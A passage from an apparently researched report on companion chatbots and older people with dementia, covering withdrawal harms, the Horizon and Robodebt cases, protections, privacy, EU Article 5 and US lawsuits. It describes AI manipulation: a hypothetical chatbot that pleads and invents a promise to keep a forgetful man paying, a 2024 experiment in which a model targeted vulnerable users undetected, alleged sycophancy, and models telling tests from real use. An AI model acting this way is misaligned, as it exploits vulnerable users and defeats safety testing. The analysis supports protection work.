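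One resident said afterwards, "I have a friend and he left." This resident had liked seeing people through the robot, so they may have missed their visitors as much as the robot itself. Another resident had also enjoyed the visits but expected no change in his life, because he had a telephone beside his bed. His answer fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a person's loss depends on the value of the alternative.

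If a companion chatbot fails, there is no relative on the other end who could telephone instead. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* describes a situation closer to this one, in which five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis lived with a small talking robot. Psychological tests showed no consistent improvement, but the women enjoyed the conversations, and four of them wanted to keep using the robot after the study. Researchers who lend robots to people in this position therefore cause them a loss when the trial ends.

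Is that loss a harm, or only the end of a benefit? Suppose S is a person's average distress over several weeks. The effect of withdrawal, compared with never having had the robot, is

W = S(after withdrawal) − S(before the robot came)

If W is zero, the person is doing as well as they were before they had the robot. If W is above zero, having the robot and then losing it may have left them worse off. Dementia also gets worse with time, so researchers would need a similar group without a robot to separate the two effects.

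One study with nearly the right design measured care home residents with dementia for eight weeks, gave them a robot called Kabochan for eight, took it away for eight and then brought it back for eight. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes the study and criticises it for leaving out the participants' impressions. Those impressions could have helped show how memory loss affects grief. Some people might soon forget the robot, while others might keep looking for it and need somebody to explain its absence every day, as Ruth does with Tom.

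### When an institution believes its computer

People can also depend on an institution that relies on a computer. The two best-documented cases show what can happen when officials trust a computer's output more than the people it concerns, though neither case involved a language model.

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system used in British post offices. Its errors produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the supposedly missing money. Prosecutors brought cases against more than 1,000 people, and courts convicted many of them between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes serious illness, alcohol addiction, bankruptcy and ruined reputations.

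According to The Independent's summary of the official July 2025 report, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Fifty-nine told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw "a real possibility" of a causal connection between Horizon and 13 suicides. Some headlines overstated this as a finding that Horizon had caused them.

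English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster therefore had to cast doubt on software whose fault records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 branches have a thief and that a software fault creates false shortfalls in 10 others. Theft would explain only 5 of the 15 shortfalls, but a court that assumed the software had no fault would attribute all 15 to theft.

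The Post Office had reason to know that Horizon could make errors, but according to the inquiry's report, quoted in STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*, it "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Employees of the Post Office and Fujitsu also knew about faults in the version of Horizon introduced in 2010.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned nothing for half the year, while she received benefits, and A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The scheme would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 as A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. She would then appear to owe money for benefits she had been entitled to.

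The law required officials to use what she had actually earned each fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that she instead had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the power to obtain those documents itself. Someone with depression, poor memory or no fixed address would have found it especially hard to disprove a debt this way.

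*Accountability and justice* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement from the Prime Minister of Australia gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

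### Disappointment or betrayal?

The people who bet on the business school model were disappointed when it predicted badly, but nobody had invited them to count on its good will. Replika's users had been invited to count on their companion's good will, and *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical paper, reports that they felt betrayed by both the companion and the company behind it.

On Baier's view, only someone capable of good will can betray anyone, so Replika's owner is more likely than the chatbot to have betrayed users. A company betrays its users, rather than merely disappointing them, if it encourages them to trust it, knows that they do, and then acts as if their trust didn't matter.

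The cases differ by this standard. Replika's owner was under pressure from a regulator and had a good reason to keep sexual content away from children, but it didn't warn the adults who would be hurt. OpenAI gave no useful notice in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in 2026. Embodied ran out of money and meant no harm, but it was careless to sell children a friend that would stop working if the company's next funding round failed, and to have no plan for that risk.

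The Post Office is the clearest case, since it defended its computer system against its own subpostmasters while its staff knew of faults. Robodebt comes close, because the government persisted for years after people had pointed out the error. The harm also continued after the debts were gone. *Accountability and justice* reports that the scheme made people less willing to trust or deal with government services, even though many can't manage without them.

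If a chatbot endangers some of its users, its owner may have to withdraw it. Other users may feel betrayed even though the decision was right. The owner can still choose how much warning to give and whether to treat users' distress as real.

People may also blame the wrong party. Some Replika users described the change as sexual rejection. A user who understands that a company altered the software can be angry with the company, but someone with dementia may be unable to follow that explanation and may conclude that a friend has become distant because of something they did.

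## Protections and their limits

A chatbot usually harms someone in several steps. It gives a manipulative or mistaken reply, the person believes it or grows attached to the chatbot, the person acts, and nobody intervenes in time. Protections can interrupt any of these steps, but protections that depend on the user's memory or judgement are least likely to help a person with dementia.

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at such protections in daily use. The researchers studied 45 people aged 60 or over with diagnosed cognitive impairment who used medical chatbots, health apps, memory-training programs or companion chatbots. They interviewed 31 of them, and doctors and relatives described the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment. Interviews can show how a protection felt and where it got in the way, but not how much harm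 it prevented.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Disclosure is meant to keep users from believing they are talking to a person. Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), companies must tell every user of an AI companion that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), said the reminder would interrupt the growth of emotional attachment.

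An opening notice that a chatbot is an AI only works while the user remembers it. If a man with dementia remembers it for ten minutes, it protects him for about 6% of a three-hour conversation. A permanent label doesn't rely on the user's memory, but the chatbot Thongbue Wongbandue talked to had both, and he still set out to meet it.

In the British experiment with GPT-5.6, an AI label did not help healthy adults resist the chatbot, but seeing its instructions did. Telling users who pays for the advice would therefore probably protect them more than telling them that a machine wrote it, but it would also give them more to understand.

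One man in Meng and colleagues' study said a notice about recording made him uneasy because he did not know what it meant. A woman who saw a warning to leave a matter to her family said, "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway." The warning worked, but someone who follows instructions in a message without fully understanding them might also follow instructions to pay.

### Limits on claims to be human or in love

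A developer can train a chatbot never to say that it is human, that it loves the user or that it will suffer if the user leaves. This changes the chatbot's replies, so it can help even a user who remembers nothing. The case for forbidding claims to be human is strong, because someone like Wongbandue would get a true answer when he asked.

Declarations of love are harder to regulate. A filter can block the words "I love you" but not every paraphrase of "I've been thinking about you all day", and some adults knowingly choose a romantic chatbot. A narrower rule could allow romance but forbid these declarations when a user is trying to leave, cancel a subscription or decide whether to spend money, to stop the chatbot from using them as pressure.

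Some systems in Meng and colleagues' study avoided intimate language, but the interviews can't show whether this reduced attachment. Neither New York's notice rule nor California's expressly forbids a chatbot from contradicting the notice later in the conversation.

### Breaks and usage limits

Breaks interrupt growing attachment and long conversations, where replies tend to get worse. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that ChatGPT shows break reminders during extended use. Some systems used by people with cognitive impairment go further and pause the conversation or suggest calling a relative.

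One man told Meng and colleagues that his doctor had recommended such a chatbot because he was "quite addicted to the internet". He joked that he could not get addicted to this one because it pushed him away. A doctor in the study approved, fearing that AI would weaken already fragile relationships. But a 72-year-old woman said she sometimes did not want to stop because it felt as if someone was keeping her company.

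The interviews do not show that breaks reduce dependence, and there are reasons to doubt it. In the SIM-VAIL audit, replacing one bad reply with a safer one improved later replies only slightly, so a pause may do little if the same conversation then resumes. The length of a conversation is also a poor measure of its danger, since two hours of talk about gardening may be harmless and one short message can persuade someone to leave the house at night.

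A person who forgets a reminder to stop using the app may reopen it at once. A fixed limit on use prevents this, but the person may not understand why the AI they consider a friend has stopped answering. Suggesting a call to a relative helps only if they have a relative who will answer.

### Cautious answers and guiding questions

Many health systems in the study gave only general information and told people to see a doctor. This makes users less likely to receive a wrong answer stated with confidence, and it also requires no memory. One man who asked whether his dizziness was serious trusted the system more because it would not give a definite answer. Another said the system always told him to ask a doctor when he just wanted "a general idea".

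Other systems helped people reason for themselves. A man who had lost his medicine remembered where it was after an app asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before. This seems more respectful than taking the decision away from him. However, the same technique could plant a false memory. If a chatbot asks, "Didn't you promise yesterday to renew?", it invites him to fill a gap in his memory with a promise he can't check.

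The questions can also be exhausting. One man with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues, "This kind of care makes me suffocate." He just wanted to chat and get information like anyone else.

### Involving carers

A carer can step in before a person acts on a chatbot's advice. One system told a man to show its answer to his daughter before deciding anything. Another required a second person to scan their face before a man could change the time of a reminder. Doctors in the study liked such checks because somebody accountable made the final decision.

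In the study by Meng and colleagues, almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict between safety and independence, as did many people with moderate impairment. One man complained of having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, and said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Meng and colleagues cite Tanis and Lewis, who argue for the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should still be able to make choices and take reasonable risks.

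People with severe impairment made almost no such complaints. A carer said of one woman, "She just does whatever she's told." She may have been content or unable to object. Some carers had taken over the difficult steps, so the person no longer encountered them. A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about receiving so little information, but now found it right for him. Restrictions should therefore change as the illness does. A company that judges them by complaints alone could conclude that they work best for the people least able to complain.

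Asking a carer to check decisions offers no protection when the user has no carer or when the carer is the one manipulating them. For example, if a widower's chatbot asks his daughter to approve a will that leaves her the house, she has a conflict of interest. A solicitor with nothing to gain would be a much better choice.

### Testing before release

Testing can stop a manipulative model before anyone uses it. According to King, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company tracks severe risks, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind ran its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

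The threshold addresses only part of the problem, because a model can flatter a confused man without anyone misusing it, and harm to a few hundred people might not count as systematic. The tests measured what the model could do, not how well a finished product's safeguards worked. King says the company is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations and that it plans to study audio, video and images.

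Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most of these efforts were voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

Averages are another problem. Suppose that 1% of users are forgetful and dependent, and that a model manipulates them in half of their conversations but manipulates everyone else in only 0.1%. If all users talk equally often, the overall rate is

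0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

A developer that accepts any rate below 1% would release this model. Reporting the rate for the worst-affected group would reveal the problem if the tests include such a group. The standard tests in the 2024 training experiment did not include one, and they did not detect the targeting.

### The conflict between protection and privacy

A company can stop its chatbot from claiming to be human without learning anything about its users. But to require a carer's approval only for people who need it, the company must first identify them. It could ask users or their families, or look for signs such as repeated questions and garbled messages. GrandGuard's private safety instructions, for example, help only when a message reveals the risk.

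Detection will also lead to restrictions on people who don't need them. Consider a hypothetical app with 100,000 older users, 5% of whom have impaired judgement. A detector that finds 80% of these people and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 4,000 people correctly and 9,500 by mistake. It would also miss 1,000 people who need protection.

To do better, the company would probably have to analyse private conversations over months. This would produce a guess at a diagnosis that the person may not have received from a doctor, and an insurer or a relative seeking money might want it. Monitoring also changes what people say. One man in Meng and colleagues' study, who knew that the system was recording him, said, "I don't dare to say everything," so he might leave out something a doctor needs to know.

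Information that helps a safety team identify vulnerable users is also useful to someone who wants to exploit them. As calculated earlier, targeting a small group of susceptible users is worthwhile only if the cue that identifies them is accurate, and an accurate safety detector provides the cue a manipulative system needs. In the 2024 experiment, the cue was a note about each user, and a company's safety file could look much the same.

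Two approaches can reduce this conflict. Protections that barely inconvenience other users, such as honest answers about being a machine and no pleading when someone cancels, should apply to everybody. People could also choose stricter protections in advance. For instance, a woman who has just received a diagnosis could name a trusted contact and ask for a day's delay on large purchases. Meng and colleagues similarly recommend letting people say which decisions they still want to make alone.

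Where detection is unavoidable, the company should keep the result out of training, advertising and sales, and delete it quickly. A relative who sees the chatbot become unusually cautious could still guess the result.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law concentrates on serious harm from manipulation. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Each has four conditions, and a system breaks the rule only if it meets all four:

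1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. Under (a), the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under (b), it exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour. Under (a), this must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
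4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the word "purposefully" as not requiring anyone to intend the manipulation. On this reading, a system can fall under (a) because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. But the Commission would not treat the behaviour as purposeful manipulation if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

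"Significant" harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A loss that is minor for most people may therefore be significant for someone with dementia.

Under the guidelines, older people's reduced cognitive capacity is a vulnerability due to age, even without dementia, and long-term mental or intellectual impairments are disabilities. Loneliness does not qualify under (b), because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it can still fall under (a). A healthy but lonely widower therefore has less specific protection than one with Alzheimer's disease.

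The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. National authorities investigate each case. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No published decision seems to have applied either prohibition to a companion chatbot. Italy's 2023 order against Replika relied on data protection law.

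### A man who keeps paying

Suppose Karl, who is 79 and has moderate dementia, lives alone in Cologne on a pension of €1,400 a month. He pays for a companion chatbot and buys it virtual gifts. When he starts to cancel, it says that it will be alone in the dark without him and that he promised yesterday to stay. He made no such promise, but he can't remember and keeps paying. For a year, he spends €300 a month, about 21% of his income.

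The chatbot is on the market, so it meets the first condition. The plea puts pressure on Karl without giving him any reason to think the service is worth the money, and the invented promise deceives him, so both techniques fit (a). The promise also exploits his memory loss, so (b) applies too. According to the European Commission, (a) should take precedence if the manipulation works regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, and (b) if it targets a vulnerable group. Here, (a) is the better fit if every customer who cancels gets the same plea, and (b) is the better fit if the chatbot invents promises only for forgetful users.

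Karl had already begun to cancel, which is good evidence that the chatbot changed his behaviour. Under (b), nobody would have to prove that the chatbot appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. This helps because the company could otherwise blame the impairment on his dementia.

The last condition is harm. Losing a fifth of a small pension for a year is probably significant harm for someone in Karl's position, and more so if he has also stopped seeing other people. If he spent only €20 a month and enjoyed the chats, the company would have a much stronger defence. The guidelines exclude from the prohibition, for example, a human-like companion that makes users more engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A plain renewal notice that states the price would also be lawful.

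The chatbot would therefore probably break Article 5 with the pleading, the false promise and the €300 a month. This could be difficult to prove. Karl can't describe conversations he has forgotten, so investigators would need the company's records. If the amount is €20 a month, EU consumer law may be more useful, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices and doesn't require significant harm.

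### American laws and lawsuits

American rules on companion chatbots focus more on notices, suicide prevention and protecting children. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The table shows whom each rule or federal step could protect.

| Measure | What it does | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York, notice | Tells users that the companion is not human | All users, but impaired adults may forget it |
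| New York, crisis protocol | Requires measures to detect and address suicidal thoughts | All users, including impaired adults |
| California, notice | Applies if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human | All users in principle, but it may miss impaired adults |
| California, crisis protocol | Requires measures against suicide and self-harm content, including referral to crisis services | All users, including impaired adults |
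| California, break reminder every three hours | Applies only to users the operator knows are minors | Children |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Examines the effects of chatbots on children | Children |
| US Senate bill, October 2025 | Would ban AI companions for minors | Children |

The "reasonable person" standard in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is a serious weakness for people with dementia. If a chatbot would fool someone with dementia but not a reasonable person, the law does not require a notice for that user. The law also excludes stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor produce replies likely to stir emotions, so the assistant in a user's kitchen might not be covered. It requires break reminders only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to find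 out. A rule that applied only when a company knew that a user had dementia would have the same flaw.

California lets people injured by a violation of its AI companion law sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The notices and crisis measures in these laws would not stop a chatbot from slowly taking someone's savings.

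Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the two federal steps in the table. The federal government has also put pressure on state AI laws through an executive order of December 2025, which called for a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. The law firm Nelson Mullins explains that the order cannot override state law as an act of Congress could, but that it makes the future of those laws less certain.

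States have turned to general consumer protection law, which covers adults as well as children. Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users in order to keep them talking, and that longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy subscriptions. If a court accepted this claim, companies could become liable for sycophancy that harms adults, including those with dementia.

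Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. These claims could cover impaired adults, but the states' public statements emphasise children. OpenAI's reply also emphasised young users, pointing to its protections for teenagers and saying it would keep improving its safeguards. California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns safeguards in AI development more broadly, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

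New York and California are leading an investigation of OpenAI that explicitly includes older people. New York's attorney general demanded documents on the company's advertising, how it retains users and its activities involving "minors and seniors", according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. Those documents could show whether OpenAI knows how its products affect older users, which outsiders can't learn from the chatbot's replies alone.
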